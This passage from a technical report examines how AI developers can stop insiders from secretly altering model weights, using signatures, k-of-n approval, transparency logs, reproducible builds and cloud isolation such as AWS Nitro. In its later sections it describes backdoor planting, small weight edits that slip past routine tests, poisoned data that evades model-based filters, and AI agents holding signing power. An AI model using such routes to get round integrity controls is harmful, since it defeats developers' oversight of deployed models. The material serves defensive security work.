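In another variant, a program's level drops to that of the least trustworthy file it has read. Biba thought this impractical because a program could lock itself out of files it needed. He also described a version that records the drop without enforcing anything. For a training run, that record would show the least trustworthy source that could have influenced the weights.

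These rules mirror older ones for protecting secrets. However, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* point out, people must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Some trust in the people with write access is therefore unavoidable.

### Separation of duties

Businesses limit this trust by dividing work among employees. In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned this practice into a model for computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In their example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. An employee who makes up an order cannot pay for it without help from colleagues.

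In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only through certified programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Whoever certifies a program is not allowed to run it.

In a weight release, an engineer might submit a checkpoint, an evaluator test it, and a release manager approve it for public servers. Each would sign the checkpoint's hash, and the only program that can write to the release store would check that all the signatures cover the same hash. Without this check, the engineer could have a harmless checkpoint tested and then release a different one. A separate person, who could not sign releases, would maintain the list of who holds each role.

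A small team may not have enough people for fixed roles. It could let an engineer submit one model and evaluate another, as long as nobody evaluates their own. Nash and Poland call this kind of rule dynamic separation of duty. The hardware can enforce it by rejecting any release in which the same person's key appears in two roles. Nash and Poland give a commercial example of such a rule that mechanisms based on the US government's security criteria could not enforce by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which followed a sensible policy with separation of duties but broke Clark and Wilson's rules. A developer can therefore separate duties without following every one of those rules.

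### Approval by *k* of *n* key holders

If each role has only one holder, a single illness can stop a release. A *k*-of-*n* scheme avoids this by accepting signatures from any *k* of *n* key holders. With three of five, the hardware could enforce it as follows:

1. The device stores five verification keys and the number 3 where ordinary software cannot change them.
2. Staff write a short proposal that contains the hash of the weights' manifest, the servers that may load them, a version number and an expiry date.
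3. Each holder who agrees signs the proposal with a key in a separate hardware token.
4. The device counts the valid signatures from different keys, so that one holder cannot sign three times, and accepts the proposal if there are at least three.
5. The device applies the same test to any request to replace a key or change the number 3.

Without that last rule, an administrator could set the number to 1 and approve everything alone.

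The holders could instead share one signing key, which suits devices that can check only one signature. To split a key *a₀* among five people so that any three can recover it, a program picks two random numbers, *a₁* and *a₂*, and computes *f*(*x*) = *a₀* + *a₁x* + *a₂x²*, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. It gives *f*(1) to the first holder, *f*(2) to the second, and so on. Any three values determine the curve and therefore *a₀*, while two reveal nothing about *a₀*. But if the holders reassemble the key on one computer, that computer's administrator can copy it. Threshold signature schemes let the holders produce a joint signature without reassembling the key.

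To see how much this helps, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. The probability of obtaining at least three of the five keys is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. If each holder is reachable with probability 90%, the same kind of sum shows that at least three are available about 99.1% of the time. The table compares this with other schemes under the same assumptions.

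| Signatures required | Attacker gets enough keys | Enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

Requiring three of five signatures is safer and more reliable than relying on a single key. Requiring all five is far safer still, but the developer could not make a release about 41% of the time.

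### One executive, three keys

The 0.12% figure assumes that the holders are independent, but they may all work for the same person. Suppose an executive can instruct three of the five, and there is a 1% chance that this executive turns against the company's rules or gives in to a threat. The scheme's probability of failure then rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. If the executive is certain to abuse the position, the scheme offers no protection. Shared equipment has a similar effect, because a flaw in signing software used by all five holders could expose every key at once.

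An executive may not need to order key holders to approve a change, because they know who decides their pay and promotion. If the company can replace a holder's key without the other holders' consent, the executive can dismiss anyone who refuses and appoint someone more compliant. The rule that three current holders must approve any new key prevents this, unless the executive already controls three.

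The executive could also get round the scheme, at greater expense, by buying new servers, loading them with different verification keys and redirecting users to them. The old servers would still enforce their rules, but users would no longer be connected to them. To prevent this, something outside the executive's control has to distinguish the approved servers from the new ones. Users' software could do this by checking attestation reports before sending a question, provided that the executive cannot change that software too.

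### A valid signature on a hostile update

In the SolarWinds attack, customers received malicious software with a valid signature. Attackers entered the systems of SolarWinds, which sells the network monitoring program Orion, as early as January 2019 (US Government Accountability Office, *Cybersecurity*, 2022). The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025), the attackers compromised the build server, the machine that turns source code into finished programs, and had it add their own code to Orion updates. The source code itself did not change, so reviewers would have found nothing wrong with it.

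FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, found that the digitally signed Orion component contained a backdoor, Ars Technica reported. The backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks and then disguised its communications as normal Orion traffic. Customers could be infected without switching off signature checks or visiting a fake website, according to BTW Media's *SolarWinds Orion and the build system compromise*. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, although the attackers later exploited only a smaller group.

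Requiring approval from three of five key holders would not have stopped this attack if all of them had signed whatever the build server produced. The attackers were outsiders, but an insider with access to a developer's build server could tamper with a model loader in the same way.

### A stolen signing key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a signed token, which the email server accepts as proof of who they are. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a key they had obtained, which Microsoft had created in 2016, to sign their own tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, they read mail at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

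A flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let a signing key meant only for consumer accounts also open the accounts of companies and governments. A developer that uses one key for research checkpoints and another for public releases could make the same mistake if its servers check that a signature is valid but not which key made it.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so altogether that year after the procedure contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff about the age of the keys still in use. People are likely to switch off a safeguard that causes outages, and a scheme for approving weights would face the same pressure.

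The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written their own alert, which relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, including theft by an insider when the company created it, but nine months later it still did not know.

Keys that approve weights are easier to protect than login keys. A login key has to sign tokens automatically all day, so it must be available to a running system. A developer releases new weights far less often, so the people who hold the approval keys can keep them offline and sign by hand.

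### Giving a key to an outsider

An outside key holder, such as an auditor or a public body, does not depend on the company's executives for a salary. In the earlier example of the executive who can instruct three holders, suppose the other two are outsiders and the hardware requires at least one of the three signatures to come from them. The executive must then also win over or compromise an outsider. With the same probabilities as before, the chance of failure falls from about 1.1% to 0.2%, and enough holders are still reachable about 98.4% of the time.

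Companies have reasons to resist requiring an outsider's signature for changes. The outsider might leak plans, react slowly or use the veto as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Giving keys to two outsiders, either of whom can sign, reduces the risk of delay or obstruction. Neither needs a copy of the weights, but both need enough evidence to judge the proposed change. A government key holder is a harder problem because it may want changes of its own, so its signature should never be sufficient without the developer's. Petrie and colleagues go further and suggest that chips could require approval from several states before a large new training run.

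### Public logs of signed versions

In the Microsoft case, the forged tokens had valid signatures, but Microsoft's identity system had never issued them. A server can detect such a mismatch with a transparency log, a public list of everything the key holders have signed, arranged in a hash tree. The server loads a model only if the approval comes with a short proof that the approval is in the log. An insider with stolen keys can still sign a poisoned model, but has to add the approval to the public log before any server will run the model. Apple keeps such a log for the software on its cloud AI servers.

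The log's operator could show servers a tree that contains the poisoned version while showing the public a tree without it. To prevent this, independent witnesses sign each new root after checking that the new tree only adds entries to the old one. The servers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

A public log needs to contain only hashes, which disclose nothing useful about a terabyte of weights. Developers may still worry about revealing their plans, because competitors could see how often the company approves something. More seriously, outsiders cannot tell from a hash whether a model is harmful. But the company's own staff know which releases they planned, and can investigate an entry that matches none of them.

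Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". By that definition, a secret change violates integrity even if a chief executive has approved it. A public log makes such a change much harder to keep secret. But logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and they do not prevent damage done before anyone reacts.

### Building the software more than once

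A second build on an independent machine would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the two programs would have differed. This check requires a reproducible build, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for model loaders. SolarWinds says in *Secure by Design* that it now builds its software in separate environments, that no single person has access to all of them, and that it compares the results before a release.

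Identical builds are difficult to produce because details such as timestamps and file order can change the output. SolarWinds says it cannot build its customer installers identically, so it compares their components instead. Hugenroth and colleagues report that Debian, a version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. They add that reproducible builds improve security only if independent parties keep repeating them.

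Hugenroth and colleagues instead propose building the software once inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs a statement linking the source code to the finished program. This took 42 seconds to start and made builds about 14% slower, or up to 68% slower with stronger isolation. The user then has to trust the maker of the TEE, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from several TEEs. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore also propose running reproducible builds in TEEs from different makers, so that the result is trustworthy if at least one of the TEEs is sound.

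None of this helps if the malicious code is in the source that everyone builds. In 2024, an attacker hid code in the release archive of XZ Utils, a common compression tool, that was not in the project's repository. Two teams building from the archive would have produced the same compromised program. To notice a difference, one of them would have had to build from the repository instead.

For an AI developer, the method suits loaders, firmware and the programs that apply safety settings. A second team can also repeat the conversion of finished weights to a smaller format, but to rebuild the weights themselves it would have to repeat the training run.

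### Delays and emergencies

A waiting period gives people time to read the log. If staff have a 50% chance each day of spotting an unplanned entry, a three-day delay gives them an 87.5% chance of catching it before any server loads the model. The servers need a source of time that an administrator cannot alter, such as dated signatures from the log's witnesses.

Delaying every change also delays repairs. When someone altered Grok's system prompt in May 2025, a three-day delay would have kept the altered prompt in use after xAI had noticed it. The best solution is for the holders to approve, with each release, one older version that servers may load without delay. Engineers can then respond within minutes, and an insider who misuses the procedure can load only that version, rather than any old checkpoint with a known flaw.

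Switching to the fallback or shutting the model down could require two signatures instead of three. At least two of the five holders would be reachable 99.95% of the time. But an attacker would have a 2.3% chance of obtaining two keys, about twenty times the chance of obtaining three. This emergency procedure should therefore never allow anyone to install new weights or settings, and any permission it grants should expire after a day unless a third holder agrees to extend it.

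Some emergencies will not fit these limits. If the fallback has the same dangerous flaw as the current version, the developer has to shut the service down until the holders approve a correction. That may be tolerable for a chatbot but not for a hospital system, and a developer under pressure will want a master key that bypasses all the other signatures. Because of that power, using the key must require at least as many holders as the ordinary procedure.

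### What approvers can know

Key holders can read a system prompt in full or check that a threshold is still 0.5, though they may overlook a bad line. When the change is to weights, they see only a hash, some test results and a summary. If one engineer or AI agent writes that summary for all five holders, a single false statement in it can lead them all to sign.

One remedy is to have each holder check something different. One holder can confirm that the hash matches the file the evaluators tested, while another compares the training record with the signed configuration. Each then signs a statement of what they checked, so an investigator can later see which check failed. This makes *k*-of-*n* approval less flexible, because holders can no longer stand in for one another unless the developer trains at least two people for each check.

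Holders also need a reliable way to see what they are signing, since malware on a laptop could display one hash and send another to the token. A token with its own screen prevents that, but people rarely compare all 64 characters. An insider who can vary an unimportant field in the manifest could match the first eight characters in about 4.3 billion attempts, which take an ordinary computer less than an hour. The token itself should therefore compare the full hash with the one in the evaluators' signed statement.

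These checks establish where the weights came from and which tests they passed, but not whether the tests were good enough. Biba wrote in 1977 that integrity means consistent adherence to a standard, whatever the standard's quality. If the release standard consists of tests on the model's answers, honest and careful key holders could still approve a model with a narrow secret loyalty like the ones that Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly missed.

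## How tenant isolation in the cloud compares

Approvals help only if the machines enforce them, and many AI developers rent their machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The provider's customers, or tenants, share its buildings and networks, and often its physical servers. Tenant isolation stops tenants from accessing each other's data and stops the provider's staff from accessing any of it. The hardware that enforces this has much in common with what a developer would need to protect against its own staff. But tenant isolation doesn't protect a developer against its own system administrators, because they work on the tenant's side of the boundary.

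### How AWS separates its customers

To share a server between tenants, a cloud provider runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the server into virtual machines with separate operating systems. In traditional designs, a management system with privileged access to the hardware runs beside the customers' virtual machines, and an administrator who logs in to it may be able to access all of those machines. AWS moved these management functions to separate processors on its Nitro Cards.

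The cards are one of three components of the Nitro System, along with the Nitro Security Chip and the Nitro Hypervisor. AWS (2024) describes the system in a security whitepaper as the platform for all instances launched since the beginning of 2018. Customers' programs run on the server's main board, while the cards handle networking, storage and management, and encrypt stored data. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the keys exist in readable form only in the cards' own memory, which neither AWS's operators nor the customer's code can reach.

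One card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's root of trust. A server starts as follows:

1. The security chip holds the main processors in reset, along with the baseboard management controller (BMC) if the server has one.
2. The controller runs its boot ROM, which measures and verifies the next stage of its firmware.
3. A Trusted Platform Module releases the keys for the rest of the controller's data only if nothing has changed. Otherwise the server goes out of service and hosts no customers.
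4. The controller checks the firmware of the main board and the BMC.
5. The security chip releases the main processors.
6. If the server needs a hypervisor, the controller supplies an approved copy through a drive that the main board can read but not write.

After start-up, the security chip intercepts every operation on the chips that store the motherboard's firmware. This matters most for "bare metal" instances, where a customer rents the whole server without a hypervisor. Without the security chip, that customer could rewrite the firmware and attack whoever rented the server next.

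The hypervisor has no shell, no networking software and no general file system. It takes commands from the controller. If code inside the hypervisor tries to contact the cards, they deny the attempt and raise an alarm.

Nitro relies on a boot ROM, signed firmware and a chip that blocks writes. The same methods protect firmware elsewhere, so tenant isolation and write protection overlap. AWS write-protects its firmware against customers and its own staff, and tenant isolation would fail without that protection.

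### Keeping the provider's staff out

AWS states that nobody, including its most senior operators, can log in to a Nitro server or read an instance's memory. Operators can do maintenance only through a limited set of authenticated, logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company making the same promise for data that customers send to GPUs.

The drawback is that AWS's engineers sometimes cannot investigate a fault on the server where it occurs and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware built for debugging. AWS accepts this and says it therefore has to test more thoroughly before release. An AI developer that shut out its own administrators would have to accept the same limits on debugging, and its software probably changes more often than a hypervisor does.

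AWS's staff still write the firmware. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, every change needs approval from another team member or stakeholder and from an experienced engineer in a special review programme. Only an automated pipeline can use the signing key, and it logs each use. AWS releases new versions to the servers in waves, and unusual behaviour triggers an automatic rollback.

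A harmful change would still receive a valid signature if it got past the reviewers or entered through the pipeline, as happened at SolarWinds. AWS can also replace the hypervisor while customers' instances are running, almost without their noticing. This lets AWS deliver security fixes quickly, and it makes customers depend on AWS's review process for whatever runs beneath their models.

### What NCC Group reviewed

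AWS hired the British security company NCC Group to examine its claims about Nitro. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German version of the resulting report, assesses seven of them. In four, AWS says its employees cannot log in to a server, reach customer content through administrative commands, read stored content, or read encrypted network traffic. In two others, it says administrative commands always require authorisation and leave a log entry. The seventh claim, which is the most relevant to integrity, is that servers run only tested and signed software and no employee can install code on them directly.

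Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven. Administrators use credentials that soon expire, and quotas limit how many machines a misused credential can affect. The design also aims to rule out special patches for individual instances and emergency procedures that bypass the controls. An AWS insider therefore shouldn't be able to slip altered software onto just one customer's machine.

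The reviewers relied mostly on interviews with Nitro's engineers and on AWS's design documents. They did no practical tests and did not check whether the finished system matches the design. They excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, and physical security from the review. Their statement that even a Nitro developer could not introduce unauthorised functions is based on AWS's account of its procedures.

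Later descriptions tend to leave this out. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes the phrase "as a matter of design", but Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as third-party verification of how AWS implements its restrictions on operators. The review is good evidence that Nitro has no planned back door for staff, but it provides little evidence about mistakes in the code.

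AWS has since produced stronger evidence for one component. In 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine for instances with its Graviton5 processors. This small part of the hypervisor controls all access to the memory of virtual machines. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) reports that AWS has proved mathematically that no unauthorised entity can read or modify a virtual machine's private data. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) states that the proof is 330,000 lines long and has been checked by a computer. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, and so far it covers the basic operations that start, run and remove a virtual machine. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

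### The developer is the tenant

Suppose a developer's system administrator logs in to a rented GPU server and replaces the approved weights with poisoned ones. The Isolation Engine's proof still holds, because the change came from inside the virtual machine, which the administrator is authorized to access. The Nitro cards encrypt and store the poisoned file, and the security chip detects no attempt to alter firmware. Users get the poisoned model even though Nitro has worked as designed.

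Separate AWS accounts can help a little. If the developer runs its public service in one account and its research in another, tenant isolation stops a research engineer from reaching the public servers. But it doesn't stop the administrators of the public service's account, who are also insiders.

AWS's *Confidential computing* makes the same distinction between two kinds of protection. The first keeps a customer's code and data away from the cloud operator. It is on by default, and AWS calls it the more important because customers ask about it most. The second, which customers have to set up themselves, lets them divide their own systems into more and less trusted parts. This can protect sensitive data from the customer's own operators, so it is the kind relevant to insiders at an AI developer.

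### What Nitro Enclaves add

For the second kind of protection, AWS offers Nitro Enclaves. An enclave is a small virtual machine that a customer starts from one of its own instances, called the parent. The enclave has its own memory and processor cores, which the parent cannot access. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* states that an enclave has no permanent storage, external network or interactive login, and that even the parent's root user cannot reach its programs or data. The enclave connects only to the parent, through a local channel.

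Enclaves can produce attestation reports, which AWS's key service can check before it releases a key. An administrator might try to look inside an approved enclave by starting it in debug mode. AWS says the hardware then reports all-zero measurements, so a key service set to require the approved values won't release the key.

The customer can configure the key service to require the exact hash of one enclave image or to accept any image signed with a particular certificate. AWS points out that the second option is more flexible, since the rule remains valid when the image changes. But it also lets whoever holds the signing key approve a malicious loader without changing the rule.

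A loader inside an enclave is much harder to tamper with than one on an ordinary server, but the enclave's lack of persistent storage causes two problems. The weights have to arrive through the parent, so the parent's administrator chooses which file the loader receives, and the loader must check that file against a signed manifest. The enclave also loses its record of the highest version number so far when it restarts, so it cannot detect a rollback without a current approval from outside.

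The narrow connection also makes enclaves poorly suited to large models. An enclave can hold keys or check signatures, but it has no direct access to a GPU, so the model itself has to run elsewhere.

### Locking a whole instance

In September 2025, AWS (2025) extended the idea to ordinary instances, including those with GPUs, by introducing attestation for whole instances. A customer prepares a disk image that no one can log in to. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends including only trusted software, making all file systems read-only, blocking network access with a firewall and allowing only authorised, logged commands. Before attestation, customers could do most of this but could not prove that a running machine was set up that way.

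The image comes with a reference measurement of all its contents. When the instance starts, a virtual security chip measures what the instance loads. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the customer can configure the key service to use a key only if the two measurements match.

The measurement describes the machine as it was at startup. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* recommends a read-only file system, with dm-verity to check its blocks. Anything programs write goes into memory and disappears at the next restart. This keeps an intruder's changes from becoming permanent, but it doesn't undo them while the machine is running. Attestation also doesn't show that the image is secure. If the customer leaves a remote login in it by mistake, the instance will still attest correctly and the administrator can get in. AWS makes the customer responsible for preventing this.

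OpenAI's 2024 post on secure AI infrastructure listed trusted computing for AI processors and tenant isolation as separate measures. A locked and attested GPU instance combines them, because it isolates the workload from the tenant's own staff as well as from other tenants.

### Who can edit the key policy

The weakest point of this arrangement may be the policy that lists which measurements the key service accepts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account and can then gain permission to decrypt the weights with a simple edit to the policy. An administrator who turns against the company already has that access, and could change the model instead of stealing it by adding the measurement of an altered loader to the list.

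The key service can run in three places. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but it has the problem just described. Running the key service on a machine that the developer owns takes the policy out of the cloud account, but this only helps against insiders if different people administer that machine. It is also difficult for the developer to get the attestation checks right. The key service can instead run inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the key never leaves it, but this is hard to build if the TEE has no permanent storage.

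Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. An administrator who edits the policy at night would then have to wait for the next planned load, when colleagues are more likely to be watching.

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google rely more on the processor makers than AWS does. Their main counterparts to Nitro Enclaves are confidential virtual machines, which run inside the TEEs of Intel and AMD processors. The processor signs the attestation report, so a customer has evidence from a second company, whereas AWS designs and operates Nitro and also signs its attestations.

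A confidential virtual machine contains the customer's entire operating system, so by default the customer's administrator can log in and change anything. Google's Confidential Space instead runs a single packaged program, and in its production version the person who starts the program cannot log in to the machine. Other parties can check which program is running before they release data or keys to it. NCC Group reviewed Confidential Space for Google in the summer of 2022.

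### Apple's attempt to exclude Apple

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple designs the chips, operates the servers and decides which models run on them, so it is both the cloud operator and the AI developer, and the staff it has to keep out are its own. Of existing services, Private Cloud Compute therefore comes closest to providing the protection that an AI developer would need against its own insiders.

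The servers start only software that Apple has signed. They have no remote login or general debugging tools, even for engineers trying to end an outage. Engineers can use only a fixed set of log messages and measurements that Apple approved in advance. Before sending a request, a user's device checks that the server's attested software appears in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

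Apple's design is meant to keep users' requests private, but it also makes secret changes difficult. An administrator cannot log in to alter a running server, and a server with altered software could not decrypt requests unless Apple had signed that software and put it in the log. Apple can still release harmful software, but only where researchers can find it. The model has equal protection only if the logged software also specifies exactly which weights it loads.

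### Who is trusted with what

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides these responsibilities for a case in which one organisation supplies a model, another runs the machines, and a third sends its data. The table summarises this division.

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved workload and protecting the model | The data owner's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
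| Data owner | Deciding what data may enter and what may be logged | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
| Platform operator | Keeping the service available and launching it correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Correct protection, measurements and updates | Model keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Application developer | The application's behaviour, permissions and logging | Unencrypted weights and model keys |
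| Key-release authority | Enforcing and auditing the release policy | Administering the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Supplying permitted inputs | The model's internals and administrative control |

Most of the last column concerns keeping secrets rather than preventing changes. The model provider is trusted to define the approved workload, and NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious image from that provider or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service. In NVIDIA's example, a customer might worry about the malicious image and the provider about the compromised administrator. At an AI developer that runs its own service, both threats could come from its own employees.

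The table treats each organisation as a single party, but a developer could give the same roles to separate teams. The most useful separation is between the team that authorises key release and the people who administer machines. Administrators could then launch only images that the key-release team had approved. The key-release team could still approve a harmful image, but it could not launch it.

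### The insiders compared

The next table shows whether each approach prevents the insiders described in the opening section from making a public server run weights that the developer has not approved.

"Tenant isolation alone" means an ordinary Nitro instance. The second approach runs the loader in an enclave or in a confidential virtual machine that allows no logins. A key service checks the loader's attestation, but the loader does not check a signature on the weights. In the third approach, secure boot verifies the loader, the loader accepts only signed weights, and hardware protects the key used to check the signatures. The machine in this approach has no trusted execution environment (TEE), and one person holds the signing key.

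| Insider | Tenant isolation alone | Enclave or confidential virtual machine | Signed weights with a hardware-held verification key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | With separate accounts | Partly | Yes |
| System administrator | No | Partly | At loading |
| Data-centre technician | Partly | Partly | At loading |
| Cloud provider's operator | By design | By design | At loading |
| Holder of a signing key | Not applicable | Depends on the key policy | No |
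| Executive with override authority | No | No | If the key holder refuses |
| AI agent with staff-like access | Depends on its account | Depends on its account | Depends on its account |

Tenant isolation stops the machine learning engineer only if the public service runs in an account that the engineer cannot use. An enclave protects the running program from the engineer, but if the loader accepts any file, someone with access to the storage can still supply a poisoned checkpoint.

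The system administrator cannot log in to the enclave but might edit the key policy or supply different weights through the parent instance. Signing the weights lets the loader reject substitutes, but on an ordinary server the administrator can still change the weights in memory after they are loaded.

In a cloud, the data-centre technician works for the provider. Nitro's encrypted drives make a stolen or swapped drive useless, and the security chip blocks software from rewriting firmware. However, NCC Group did not assess physical attacks, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors by attaching equipment to the memory. A signature check detects a swapped drive when the server loads the weights, but it does not protect against later tampering with memory.

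When a cloud provider's operators are excluded "by design", the provider has built no way for them to get in. A Nitro customer relies on AWS's firmware and review process for this, while a customer using a confidential virtual machine relies on the processor's maker to keep the provider's hypervisor out. Signed weights give much less protection against a cloud operator, because an operator who controls the layer beneath the loader could alter the weights after the loader has checked their signature.

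The holder of a signing key gains nothing from it on an ordinary instance, where no program checks signatures on models. With enclaves, the key is useful to its holder if the key policy accepts any image with the right certificate, but not if the policy names an exact image. With signed weights, the holder can approve a poisoned model alone. Requiring several key holders to approve each model prevents this, provided that the others refuse.

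An executive can order an administrator to replace the weights or edit the key policy, so the first two approaches do not help. A signature requirement helps only if the key holder refuses to sign, which is easier for someone outside the company.

The AI agent's row depends on the account it uses, because the agent has the same permissions and restrictions as the engineer or administrator whose access it is given. If the developer lets it request signatures automatically, it also in effect holds the signing key.

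A developer can combine the three approaches, and must do so on rented machines. A tenant cannot burn its verification key into the fuses of AWS's servers, but it can put the key inside the locked image, next to the loader that uses it. If an administrator replaces the key, the image's measurement changes and the key service no longer releases the weights. The signature check prevents the administrator from supplying a different file, and the TEE or Nitro's isolation protects the weights in memory after the check.

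This combination blocks the administrator's attacks through the file and the running machine, but not through the key policy. The developer therefore has to protect that policy like the verification key, for example by keeping it in an account that no server administrator can use and requiring several people to approve each edit. Users' software also has to check the attestation report, or the administrator can redirect its traffic to an ordinary instance.

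## Costs, competing priorities and current requirements

Combining all these protections would take money and time and reduce a developer's flexibility. The developer could instead put the same effort into cheaper measures, such as inspecting training data, testing finished models or vetting staff.

### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

An insider who wants to plant a backdoor can tamper with the weights or the training data, and the data is often the easier target. Banerjee and Aarne point out that companies get most data for later training stages from private sources, which outsiders can rarely reach, and probably vet that data less strictly than text from the public web. An insider who can read the company's filters can write examples that get past them.

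Two recent experiments make inspection look even less reliable. In Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In the other experiment, a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

Tampering with weights looks easier to handle. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits below data poisoning because crude edits leave visible traces, and they recommend checksums to detect swapped files. Computing checksums costs almost nothing and needs no special processor. The incidents at xAI, ByteDance and the Beijing company involved a prompt, running jobs and deleted files, and no insider secretly replaced the weights of a model in public use. Stricter reviews and closing old accounts promptly would have dealt with much of this.

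This argument is persuasive about data but weaker about weights. Someone who poisons data has to wait for a training run and cannot be sure of the result, while someone who swaps the weights can train the substitute privately, test it until it works and install it in an afternoon. If a company gets better at catching poisoned data, swapping becomes the more attractive attack. Some of the controls that protect weights also protect data, since an insider cannot add examples to a signed data list without a new signature.

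Legal deterrence is uncertain too. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested it on an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

### Whether small edits leave traces

Banerjee and Aarne base their claim about traces on two crude examples, zeroed weights and random noise. Noise affects the model's loss (its measured error on test text), but a small edit aimed at one behaviour may not.

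If an edit raises the loss by *δ* on a fraction *p* of the test text and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss rises by *pδ*. Random noise affects nearly all the text, so *p* is close to 1, and a rise of 0.5 would stand out in a log where the loss is usually about 2. A backdoor might affect only one passage in a million. Even if the loss on that passage rose by 5, the average would rise by 0.000005, which nobody would notice. If the trigger never appeared in the test text, the backdoor might not change the average at all.

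Experiments also suggest that the claim does not extend to careful edits. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which training on a fairly small number of examples removed a model's safeguards but left its capabilities intact. BadEngram planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, and PrisonBreak removed safety training with at most 25 bit flips. These results, which come from different models and methods, show that a small edit can be harmful, but not that every small edit would escape a developer's routine tests.

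A hash detects all of these edits in a stored file. The checksums that Banerjee and Aarne recommend against swaps therefore work equally well against targeted edits, as long as no administrator can change the reference hash or the program that checks it. Hardware adds the most value here, and it only has to protect a verification key, a checking program and a 32-byte hash. A developer can protect these without moving the whole model into a trusted execution environment (TEE), but the model would then have no defence against changes in memory.

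### Slower research and delayed repairs

The most obvious drawback is waiting for approvals, which also take staff time. If a team makes 40 changes a week and three people spend ten minutes checking each one, approvals take 20 hours of staff time. Signing ranges of allowed values, as with classifier thresholds, reduces the number of approvals. If 36 of the 40 changes fall within approved ranges, the remaining four take two hours. Leaving small experiments unsigned saves more time. The processors add little delay, since NVIDIA measured a performance loss of 1% to 7.5% in its own tests of confidential computing.

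Other security measures slow research too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that protecting research ideas against highly capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. A signature check on a release is a modest burden compared with those measures.

Another reply is that AI agents will handle much of the extra work and waiting. An agent can fill in a manifest, rebuild a loader for comparison or wait overnight for a signature while other agents work on something else. This is plausible for preparing changes, but agents also produce more changes. Suppose engineers submit 20 a day and the approvers can properly review 30. If agents raise the number submitted to 200, the backlog grows by 170 a day. Letting agents approve changes would clear the backlog, but it would give signing power to the software insiders that the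 controls are meant to restrain. People would therefore still have to give the most important approvals.

Delays are harder to justify for emergency fixes. A pre-approved fallback lets engineers restore an older model within minutes, but a new correction has to wait for signatures. Engineers may also be unable to inspect a locked machine to find the fault. Gekker and colleagues list this among the problems that keep companies from using confidential computing. For secure weight modules, they suggest signed error reports and limited measurements that do not reveal weights. They also recommend that staff rehearse incidents such as a compromised training run and decide who has the authority to act. Rehearsals would show a developer whether its key holders can respond in time, but some delay would remain.

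### Dependence on the hardware vendor

A developer that stops trusting its administrators has to trust a hardware vendor instead. Gekker and colleagues note that in systems built on trusted execution environments (TEEs), key management defaults to the vendor. The developer also depends on the vendor for security fixes, and a firmware update changes the measurements in attestation reports. If the developer does not approve the new measurements in time, its key service may not release keys to the updated machines.

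Changing vendors is also difficult. The industry has no common way to verify reports from different hardware, such as AMD's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs, so each new type needs its own checking software. Gekker and colleagues propose a shared report format and shared tools, which would make switching easier.

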